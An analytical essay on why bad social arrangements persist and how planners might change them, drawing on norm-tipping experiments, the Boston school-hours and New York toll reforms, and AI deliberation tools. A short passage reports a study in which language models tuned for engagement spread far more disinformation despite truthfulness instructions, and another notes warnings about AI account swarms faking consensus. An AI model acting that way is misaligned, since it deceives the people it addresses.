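People's opinions are harder to see than which side of the road they drove on in Sweden, so a bad arrangement can last with very little real support if everyone overestimates that support. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people misstate in public what they want because of social pressure. In a 1991 article on the East European revolutions and the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argued that preference falsification explains how governments that look secure can collapse within weeks.

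Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, and the other seven need to see three, four and so on up to nine. The first person protests and nobody joins. Then one of the two loses patience and joins the lone protester. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are in the street. An observer would have seen no difference between the two situations beforehand. Kuran concluded that such revolutions will keep taking people by surprise, including many who join them. A planner or a secret police force with access to private messages might predict them better.

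Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what happens when people learn what others privately think. They asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes, but most of the men underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the true figure, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others.

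Bursztyn and colleagues contacted the men again about four months later. Among wives whose husbands had learned the true figure, 16 percent had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. More of them had also been to an interview, but they were not clearly more likely to have such a job. In another experiment, with a local company, women who learned how much support there was tended to switch from a job they could do at home to a better-paid version outside it.

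The law was also changing, which may have made people more willing to act. The American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) notes that Saudi women gained the right to drive in 2018, along with other new freedoms. The misperception also didn't extend to every related question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but found quite different patterns in questions about the effect on the family. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a false belief was holding some couples back, and an adviser with an honest survey can correct such a belief.

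### A minority that won't move

If people already judge one another correctly, somebody has to change first. Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10 percent, in simulations, to 40 percent, in studies of women in leadership. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people were paired at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then sent in confederates who always typed a different one.

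In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of members, and by the end only 6 percent of the other members, on average, were using the confederates' chosen name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the others adopted the name. In one pair of groups, the name spread only in the group with one more confederate.

A quarter is surprisingly few because the two names were equally good, so someone responding to the whole group would have switched only after half of it had. But people seem to have responded to roughly the last dozen partners they had met. If a quarter of the group always types the new name, someone else has a 1.4 percent chance of having met it in at least seven of their last 12 rounds. If the minority is 15 percent, the chance is only 0.07 percent. Each person who switches after such a run makes another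 switch more likely for a while. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be a universal figure. In their model, the necessary minority is larger when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half.

Their confederates didn't mind losing money, but in most real cases the people who go first do. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) left it to participants to start a change, and many groups kept the old norm. The study put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, people met in pairs and chose blue or green. If their choices differed, both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had the rarer colour. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, they came to earn more from green, and they knew how fast this was likely to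 happen.

If b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty, a person benefits from switching once a share of 0.5 − 0.5b/p of the group has switched. This tipping threshold is 30 percent when the gain is 40 percent of the penalty, and 43 percent when the gain is 14 percent of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35 percent and would not change if it was higher. They also tried several ways of helping groups with a threshold of 43 percent to change.

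| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what people in other groups preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
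| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, people who still preferred blue chose high penalties first. Others who wanted green then did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition. These groups kept blue in place even though nobody in them had any special power and nearly everyone ended up preferring green.

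The poll's effect is the most interesting result for a planner. Everyone saw the poll result at the same moment, and each person knew that the others had seen it too. Participants learned little about preferences from it, because they could already work out by then that most of them preferred green. Faster news of what people were doing had no such benefit. Would-be leaders mostly learned from it that nobody was following, and they made fewer attempts than in the baseline groups. The prize produced leaders, but it didn't reward the slightly more cautious people who had to come next.

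### Paying people to sign

Most of the people who led a change in these groups would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. A contract can remove the risk of leading. Someone who signs an assurance contract such as Wait Until 8th loses nothing if the others don't sign, but gains nothing either, so a pledge nobody signs is also an equilibrium. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers if the project fails.

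Suppose ten people each value a project at 10, and it costs 80. The organiser offers all of them the same contract. If everyone signs, each pays 9 and the project goes ahead. If anyone refuses, the project is cancelled, and each person who did sign receives 1.

| | The other nine all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You sign | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 |
| You refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing leaves each person better off by 1 whatever the others do, so nobody has to guess what the others will choose. Everyone signs, and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser collects 90, spends 80 and keeps 10 for taking the risk.

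The organiser has to know what the project is worth to each person. If one of the ten values it at only 8, that person would lose 1 by signing along with everyone else. That person refuses, the project fails, and the organiser owes the other nine a bonus. The project must also need all ten signatures to go ahead. If nine were enough, someone who expected the other nine to sign would refuse and enjoy the project for free. A planner that predicted people's values well could set better terms, but private information limits how much better.

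In laboratory experiments on crowdfunding, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that refund bonuses led people to contribute earlier and increased the number of projects that succeeded. Pledges of money are easier to enforce than pledges about future behaviour, because an organiser can collect the money when people sign. A parent who pledges not to buy a child a phone can still buy one two years later.

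### Going halfway

A norm may also be easier to leave in two steps than in one. Economists have studied this in Somalia, where 98 percent of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. Somalis distinguish between an extremely invasive form, Pharaonic, and a less invasive one, Sunna. Until the late 1980s, nearly all girls who were cut underwent the Pharaonic form. In the early 1990s, after human-rights campaigns, religious leaders began to reject Pharaonic cutting and accept Sunna cutting as consistent with Islam, and most families switched to Sunna.

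Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2021), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, asked when an intermediate norm leads to abandonment of a practice and when it persists as a new equilibrium. In their model, a family weighs its own preference against the disapproval of families that choose differently. Suppose the severe form of cutting is worth 0 to a family, the milder form 3 and no cutting 6. Disapproval costs a family 2 if it is one step away from its neighbours and 8 if it is two steps away.

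| What the neighbours do | Severe form | Milder form | No cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe form | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Milder form | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| No cutting | −8 | 1 | 6 |

Where everyone practises the severe form, no family would give up cutting altogether, but each would move to the milder form. Once they all have, each would rather stop cutting, so the milder form is a stepping stone. But if people who practise the milder form disapprove more strongly of not cutting, so that the penalty for the second step is 4 instead of 2, stopping is worth 2 and staying is worth 3, and families keep the milder form.

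Gulesci and colleagues compared the model with a survey of 4,130 households in 141 communities. The data were consistent with a further move towards abandonment only in places where people expected little disapproval for not cutting. However, *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) presents two later tests by the same team, and both suggest that the milder form is not a stepping stone in Somalia. These tests use as few as 38 to 60 observations, so they are inconclusive. In a simulation based on the same estimates, persuading 10 percent of people to move from the milder form to none was enough for the rest to follow.

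A planner could therefore do harm by recommending the halfway norm everywhere. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues warn in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (2025) that it may become the new norm. According to the 2021 version, where the severe norm would have collapsed by itself, a milder alternative usually slows the change or stops it partway. Some people would reject the method even if it worked, because it means endorsing an injury to children, and the model doesn't address that objection. Delay also matters more here than with a file format, because a family can choose again only when another daughter reaches the age for cutting.

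### Whether it is a trap at all

These methods assume that people keep up a custom mainly because others do. The political scientist Gerry Mackie made this argument about female genital cutting in 1996 by comparing it with foot-binding in China. In Mackie's account, parents bound their daughters' feet because men's families expected it of a bride, so no family could stop alone without harming its daughter's chances of marriage. The practice had lasted about a thousand years when reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it meant that daughters with natural feet could find husbands. In one rural county, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to almost zero in 1919.

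Mackie predicted that pledges could end genital cutting just as quickly, and campaigners in several African countries later organised public declarations by whole villages. If Mackie is right, the share of families in a community who cut their daughters should be close to 0% or 100%, because any share in between would rise or fall toward one of those extremes.

In 2015 Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there paint a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, so the researchers could estimate how common cutting was by looking at the feet of girls starting school. Cutting rates varied smoothly across communities from low to high, and families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not. The researchers concluded that cutting in these communities was not a coordination norm and that families differed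 in what they wanted.

A defender of Mackie could reply that a village may contain several circles of intermarrying families, that either all or none of the families in each circle follow the custom, and that averaging over the circles would hide the gap. But the Sudanese data are still a serious problem for anyone who treats every harmful custom as a trap. Where families want different things, persuading a third of them may change little more than a third of the outcomes. Campaigners would have to change what the other families value or what they stand to lose. Yanagizawa-Drott's (2026) survey of research on norms in developing countries separates these causes: what people value in an action itself, what they gain from it materially, and how others will react.

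A trial in the 141 Somali communities shows why the diagnosis matters. More than 8,000 men and women attended meetings where they voted anonymously on abolishing the Pharaonic form and guessed how the vote would go. On average, they overestimated support for keeping it. In some communities, the organisers announced the result. In others, they asked people who favoured abolition to step into a circle in front of everyone, to imitate the campaigners' declarations. In some they did both, and in the rest the meeting ended after the vote.

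Announcing the result raised, from 3.6 to 6.8 percent, the share of daughters who were uncut and whose parents planned to keep them that way. The public declaration made no clear difference. The effect on the Pharaonic form is less certain. Gulesci reports in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* that correcting the misperception reduced it by 39 percent after two years. La Ferrara shows a fall of about a third in a measure that also counts parents' plans, but this could be due to chance. She also groups the meetings by how much support for abolition people had expected.

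| Daughters who underwent the Pharaonic form | Vote only | Result announced | Public declaration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings that expected more support | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Meetings that expected less support | 3.8% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 4.1% |

The declaration seems to have helped where people already expected support and may have backfired where they didn't. The percentages are small, so the pattern needs confirming, but it makes sense because people who see a half-empty circle learn that change is unpopular. A full circle, however, is not reliable evidence of support. In 81 percent of communities, at least as many people stepped into the circle as had voted for abolition in secret, which suggests that some of them were going along with the crowd, as Kuran would expect. A planner that knew people's expectations could choose between the two methods village by village.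 If it didn't know them, announcing the result of an anonymous vote looks safer.

### Machines in the group

Software has already helped people coordinate in a simple game. In 2017 the sociologists Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed 4,000 people in networks of 20. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours, and could see only those neighbours. Groups often got stuck because no one could fix a remaining clash without causing another. Shirado and Christakis added three bots to some networks. When the bots held central positions and chose at random 10 percent of the time, they cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent. Like the accidents in the 1993 models, their random choices pushed the group out of a state that no careful player would leave. But all the players wanted the same outcome, and the bots didn't need to persuade anyone.

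Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used 24 copies of a language model instead of people. The copies played a naming game much like Centola's, in random pairs, with points for matching. Each copy had a record of only its last five rounds and no information that it was part of a group. With all four models tested, the group settled on a shared name, in three cases within about 15 rounds. Some names won much more often than others, even when a single copy showed no preference between them. This bias appeared only after a few rounds of play, as the copies reacted differently to similar histories of success and failure.

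Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the other name. The share of these copies needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. One model abandoned its weaker convention without any committed copies. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the wide range is still a reason against treating a quarter as a general threshold, and against using simulated populations to forecast where a human one will tip. A planner that tested a reform on copies of a language model could get a confident answer that reflected the model's own bias.

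Bots that never give up would also make a committed minority cheap to create. Centola and colleagues mention China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government rewards for steering online discussions towards national pride. In 2025 Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on both naming experiments, and other researchers warned that swarms of AI-run accounts could fake wide agreement. If people come to suspect this, honest polls will have less influence too, because the Saudi and Somali results depended on participants believing the numbers.

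This evidence mostly supports the missing-design view, particularly the part about finding a way to reach a better arrangement. It applies to conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and to customs whose support people overestimate. In those cases a date, a poll or a well-written contract brought about changes that years of private dissatisfaction had not, and none of them required a very intelligent planner. But in Efferson's Sudanese villages, many families were not waiting for others to stop, so a planner could not have got them all to stop by announcing a date.

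## Two reforms that had a design: Boston school hours and the New York road toll

In December 2017, Boston's school district told parents, who wanted different things, that most of the city's public schools would have new hours from the following autumn. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built an algorithm to produce the timetable, which would have let teenagers sleep later and saved money. The district dropped the plan about two weeks later. In 1952, an economist proposed charging drivers to enter New York's crowded streets, but the city's first such toll did not begin until January 2025. Both reforms had designs but were dropped or delayed, so they are a harder test of the missing-design view than kidney exchange, which spread once economists had a workable method.

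### How buses decide when school starts

Boston's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several of them. If three schools that need ten buses each all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start an hour apart and are close enough together, the same ten buses can serve all three. If the 7:30 school is a high school and the district wants to move it to 8:30 so that its students can sleep later, the district can pay for ten more buses or give the 7:30 start to an elementary school.

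A bus can serve another school only if it reaches that school's first stop in time, so the best routes and the best school hours depend on each other. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, the MIT team, won a competition the district had launched to solve this problem. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes how their algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, the algorithm drew up several sets of routes for each school, then chose the combination that made the most use of each bus. Ten short routes can be better than nine long ones if the short ones finish early enough for all ten buses to serve another school.

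The district adopted the new routes in the summer of 2017. They cut the fleet by 7 percent, or about 50 buses, and freed about $5 million a year for other uses. They did not change school hours, so nobody had to get up two hours earlier.

The team then extended the model to choose school start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes this task as balancing transport costs against several competing aims. Officials wanted later starts for teenagers, whose body clocks make early mornings hard. They also wanted young children to get home before dark, good hours to be shared fairly among racial groups, and medically fragile students to have priority. The algorithm could search about 10¹²⁰ possible timetables in half an hour, but people had to decide how much each aim should count.

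### Who would have gained and who would have lost

| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |

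The figures by race come from WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). The plan would have saved another $12 million a year. But it would have changed the hours at 85 percent of schools, and the median change was an hour. At 17 elementary schools the change was two hours or more, according to a city councillor's office cited in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some children would have started school at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finished in the early afternoon.

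The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the timetable as fairer because white children had held more than their share of the desirable start times. But among elementary pupils, the plan would have made the groups equal by giving all of them, including Black and Latino children, more early starts, with the largest increase for white children. Teenagers' gains outweighed this in the overall figures. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 54 percent of students in every major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, even among white students, only 39 percent did.

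Civil-rights groups rejected the claim of fairness. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations argued that equal changes in school hours harm some families more than others. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so they were less able to collect a child at 1:15 or pay someone else to. At one YMCA, after-school care for two children cost more than $700 a month even when school ended at 3:25.

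Some families wanted the new hours. A mother whose children started at 9:30 told NBC Boston that this was far too late for young children. Even among teenagers, the gain was less clear than sleep research suggests. A youth programme asked about three dozen high school students, and all of them opposed the change, according to Citizens for Public Schools (2018), a campaign group. Leaving school later would have clashed with paid work and collecting younger siblings. Three dozen students from one programme can't represent the whole city.

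After the school committee unanimously approved the plan, more than 80 people signed up to speak against it at one meeting, where parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms". A petition gathered about 8,500 signatures, and Michelle Wu, the president of the city council, threatened to vote against the schools' budget. On 22 December, Chang withdrew the timetable in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, saying it would disrupt families more than the district had intended.

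### Why families refused

One explanation is poor consultation. The district had held 17 community meetings and collected more than 16,000 responses over 18 months, but Citizens for Public Schools complained that officials asked parents only for general opinions and never showed them the changes under consideration. A parent could support later start times for high schools without realising that this might mean a 7:15 start for a seven-year-old.

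Another explanation is that the losses were large and fell on particular schools, while many of the gains were spread thinly. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had signed an article criticising the city's decision process. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes later meeting the algorithm's designers and seeing a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although only about 15 percent of families in the school system were white. Ito suspects that families who liked their new hours paid less attention. That may explain who came to the meetings, but the civil-rights groups also objected, so the opposition was not limited to privileged parents.

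Families may also have disagreed with the aims. Wu thought no school's hours should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Citizens for Public Schools opposed any cut in transport spending and wanted a larger budget. Chang and committee members admitted there was little research on how such early starts affect young children. The team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, as The Regulatory Review notes, but a more stable timetable would have been less equal.

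The explanations overlap, but the protesters' own statements suggest they hadn't simply misunderstood the plan. The civil-rights groups, Wu and four other councillors all applauded later starts for high schools. They objected to who would bear the burden. With a fixed number of buses, other pupils had to take the early starts that teenagers gave up, and better publicity wouldn't have changed that.

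Boston still needed to reuse its buses. Wu later became mayor, and by spring 2025 the city had moved almost all its schools to a 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 start, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*. Most buses can now make three runs each morning, which solves the transport problem but doesn't settle which children should start early.

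### From Vickrey's idea to a toll

In 1952, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging New York's drivers for congestion. A driver who enters a crowded street slows everyone behind, but has no reason to consider their lost time. Komanoff (2026), in *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, estimates that each minute of driving in central Manhattan delays other drivers by a combined two minutes. A toll makes drivers pay for some of this delay, so those who value the trip least take the train, travel at night or stay at home.

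Works in Progress' *New York’s long road to congestion pricing* (2024) recounts the city's attempts to introduce such a charge.

| Year | Proposal | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tolls on the free bridges into Manhattan | The motoring lobby |
| 1971 | Bridge tolls to keep subway fares low | The state legislature |
| 1973 | Bridge tolls as part of a clean-air plan | An act of Congress in 1977 that allowed other measures instead |
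| 1987 | $10 to enter Manhattan below 59th Street | Businesses and trade unions |
| 2007 | $8 for cars entering below 86th Street | The state legislature |

The lack of a workable design explains part of the delay until the 1990s. Collecting tolls in the 1970s would have required booths. Queues at the booths might have stretched back into Brooklyn, and the idling cars would have added to the air pollution the tolls were meant to reduce. Singapore began charging electronically in 1998. London's charge followed in 2003 and cut traffic by 18 percent. By 2017 many American roads used cameras to charge drivers without stopping them. But New York took more than two decades to follow London, and for most of that time a workable design existed but the votes to adopt it did not.

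Mayor Michael Bloomberg, who proposed the toll in 2007, needed permission from the state legislature. He had spent heavily to help Republicans keep control of its upper house, then asked Democrats for their support and demanded a vote within three days. The toll revenue would have gone to public transport, but legislators from the suburbs and outer boroughs feared angering the drivers they represented. They also called the toll unfair to working people, although 85 percent of commuters to the centre of Manhattan used public transport and few poor New Yorkers drove there.

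The subway's decline made the need for transport money more urgent. The share of trains finishing within five minutes of schedule fell from 85.4 percent in 2011 to 66.8 percent in 2016. A passengers' group, the Riders Alliance, campaigned to make the public blame Governor Andrew Cuomo, who controlled the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the agency that runs the subway. Cuomo had opposed a congestion charge but began supporting one in 2017. In the 2018 election, supporters of the charge replaced several of its opponents in the legislature.

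The toll became law in 2019 as part of the state budget. The law reserved 80 percent of the money for subways, buses and the Staten Island Railway, and 10 percent for each of two suburban railways. Legislators from places that would pay more could therefore point to the transit funding their voters would get, or say they had voted for other parts of the budget. Drivers from New Jersey would also pay, but they had no representatives in New York's legislature.

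New York's law specified how much the toll should pay for and left the price, along with most exemptions, to an unelected board, so legislators didn't have to vote on the price. Komanoff, a policy analyst who had campaigned for the toll for years, told Works in Progress that supporters "focused on the gain, not the pain". Boston's school district did the reverse, publishing every school's new hours while the benefits still sounded vague. So openness about losses probably isn't what got New York's plan through.

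The losses became visible later. The first Trump administration withheld federal approval, which came only in 2023, and the MTA then set the toll at $15 for cars. In June 2024, weeks before charging was due to begin, Governor Kathy Hochul halted the toll because she feared its effect on that year's elections. Supporters rallied to demand that she go ahead. She eventually did, cutting the toll to $9, and charging began on 5 January 2025.

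### After the toll began

MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release giving the official account of the first year, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11 percent. Morning traffic at the bridges and tunnels moved 23 percent faster on average, and weekday traffic inside the zone moved 4 percent faster. The toll raised over $550 million after expenses, compared with a projected $500 million. The release also mentions record Broadway ticket sales, which are evidence that the toll didn't empty the district, though they are little evidence that it increased sales.

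Komanoff is less enthusiastic, although he had long wanted the toll. Data from taxis and Ubers suggest that speeds in the zone were barely higher than a year earlier. But speeds had been falling by about 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, so the toll may have done more to stop traffic getting slower than to make it faster. Komanoff had also expected net revenue of at least $60 million a month, but raising even $50 million proved difficult. Free repeat trips and drivers with hidden or false number plates might account for some of the gap.

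Opinion became less hostile after the toll began. In a Siena College poll in December 2024, 51 percent of New York State voters opposed the toll and 29 percent supported it. In another Siena poll in March 2025, 40 percent of the state's voters wanted it to end and 33 percent wanted it to stay, while New York City voters preferred to keep it by 42 percent to 35. The questions differed, so the polls don't measure the change exactly. Stockholm provides better evidence that experience can win people over. It tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, and residents who had mostly opposed it beforehand then voted narrowly to keep it. One would expect this result if status quo bias had made people reject a reform they would later like.

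In 2025 the US Department of Transportation tried to withdraw the approval it had granted the toll under President Biden. The MTA sued, and a judge blocked the department from ending the toll or retaliating while the case continued. Earthjustice, which was on the winning side, reports in *We Beat Trump on Congestion Pricing* that a federal court in New York ruled against the department on 3 March 2026. The ruling keeps the toll in place unless a higher court or Congress overturns it. The toll is due to rise by $3 in 2028 and again in 2031.

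Boston and New York refute the idea that a good design will generally be adopted once it exists. They can't show how often good designs fail, because people write about reforms that cause a fight and seldom about those that pass quietly. They also can't show which change mattered most in New York, where the subway crisis, the governor's change of position and the election came within about two years of one another. An advanced planning system might have sped up the technical work there, but it would have done little to help Bloomberg, whose plan failed because he lacked allies.

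### Could better consultation have saved the Boston plan?

San Francisco is the closest thing to a second attempt. Delarue and Martin, from the Boston team, worked with Zhen Lian on new hours, which took effect in 2021, for all 133 of the city's public schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, their account of the project, calls it the first American change in school hours driven by optimisation. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the researchers looked for timetables that were good enough instead of a single best one. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs so the computer could produce a timetable in tens of seconds. District officials ticked the constraints they cared about in a spreadsheet and saw which timetables remained. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

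The tool probably helped, but San Francisco also had two advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts for older students, so the district couldn't keep its old hours. The pandemic had also moved classes online, which had already disrupted families' usual mornings. The tool was mainly for officials, so its success doesn't show that parents will accept a loss if they can explore the alternatives themselves.

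INFORMS's press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff surveyed after the change approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of about 5,800 answers, breaks down satisfaction on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

| Parents whose school got | Average satisfaction |
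|---|---|
| Their first choice of hours | 4.09 |
| Their second choice | 2.73 |
| Their third choice | 1.84 |
| All respondents | 3.26 |

So even in the successful case, people mostly judged the timetable by what they got from it. San Francisco's reform survived without persuading the parents who were unhappy with it.

Ito thinks Boston families who understood the aims would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall. He suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents spends several days discussing a policy. But The Regulatory Review says the losers would probably have objected however well officials explained the plan.

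AI could make such discussions cheaper to run. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and showed the group the statements that did best. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system revised it using their criticisms.

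More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time when it was compared with one by a human mediator, a fellow participant offered a bonus for writing a popular statement. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's opinion. But the mediators were not professionals, and nobody in the experiments had to live with a decision.

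A Kentucky county used similar methods on a larger scale in 2025. Nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green voted online on one another's ideas for the area's future, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, helped sort and summarise the ideas. More than 2,000 of them won at least 80 percent agreement. A council can use such results to learn what residents care about, but they are less useful for deciding which neighbourhood gets the new road, because people can approve of an idea without hearing what they would have to give up for it.

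People agree on a general statement more easily than they accept a loss. In Boston, the district, the councillors, the NAACP and most of the protesters could have signed a machine-proposed statement that high schools should start later as long as young children don't suffer for it. They would have disagreed again as soon as someone listed the elementary schools that would start at 7:15.

Newer systems can help people choose from the list. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested language models that help someone choose a school timetable by talking. The test used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Other language models played principals, parents and officials, each with hidden preferences. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the helper found the timetable that best suited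 its user 65 percent of the time when the two went back and forth, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange, even when the user tried to explain everything at the start.

This would address a weakness of the Boston consultation. Parents who said they wanted high schools to start later might have discovered, when they saw a draft, that they cared more about keeping their younger child's school hours the same. The district could have learned this from thousands of families before the vote, and might have limited every change to an hour. But the simulated users had fixed preferences and nothing at stake, while real parents might exaggerate. Each conversation also served only one person. A helper would find different timetables for parents at different schools, and someone would still have to choose between them.

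Compensating families might have done more than talking with them. After-school care at one Boston elementary school cost $325 a month per child. At that price, the $12 million that the new timetable would have saved could have covered care for about 3,700 children over a ten-month school year, though care starting at 1:15 would have cost more. The district planned to spend the savings in classrooms. It had also promised support for after-school care, but Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the school committee that she already couldn't afford it and asked who would pay. New York's legislators, by contrast, had specified in law where the toll money would go.

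## Who would enforce a new arrangement and control the planner

New York's law on toll money can be enforced because a court can order the transport agency to obey it. Rival countries have no such court above them. Citizens also lack one when their ruler controls the judges, which is why Acemoglu's double commitment problem is so hard to solve. A planner might design a good arrangement for these cases, but someone would have to enforce it, and an enforcer strong enough to hold a government to its promises could use that strength for other purposes.

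### The case for one authority

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, imagines a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999 while the others drop to $699, so more farmers do the same. Once 400 have switched off, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone used a filter, and the farmers still using one earn $300.

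The 1,000 farmers on Alexander's lake face a prisoner's dilemma. A pact to use filters doesn't help, because each farmer still saves $300 a month by switching a filter off and loses only $1. A fine of $300 a month would solve the problem, but Alexander argues more broadly that whoever sets the fine has competitors too. Politicians who know that prison terms are too long, for example, still support them because they could lose an election if one released convict kills someone. A country that forbids dangerous weapons research may likewise lose to one that allows it.

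Alexander concludes that people can escape only by putting a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe to look after what they value, and suggests that a superintelligent machine could fill this role. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this passage in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* and notes that Alexander first calls the choice between tyranny and failed coordination a hard trade-off, but later accepts a substantial risk of tyranny.

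Some experimental evidence suggests that competition weakens restraint. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post about the study, argues that the pressures Alexander described among people apply to AI agents in exactly the same way. But the simulation had no regulators or courts, so it provides little evidence about how well such institutions restrain those pressures.

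Alexander's gardener is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine that hardly anyone notices from day to day. It could even be a moral code whose followers favour one another, if it spread so widely that adopting it became everyone else's best option. Any singleton could stop an arms race, because it would have no rivals.

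Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he also describes the risks. People can now leave a badly run country, and its rivals may overtake it or give its citizens an example to follow. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

### What people manage without a ruler

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply from a blogger who prefers decentralised solutions, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish. It suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would be enough to solve many of these problems. That wouldn't be enough at the lake. A farmer who switches off the filter saves $299, and giving 5 percent weight to the other 999 farmers' losses offsets only about $50 of that. The farmer would have to weight those losses at about 30 percent to have a reason to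 keep the filter on.

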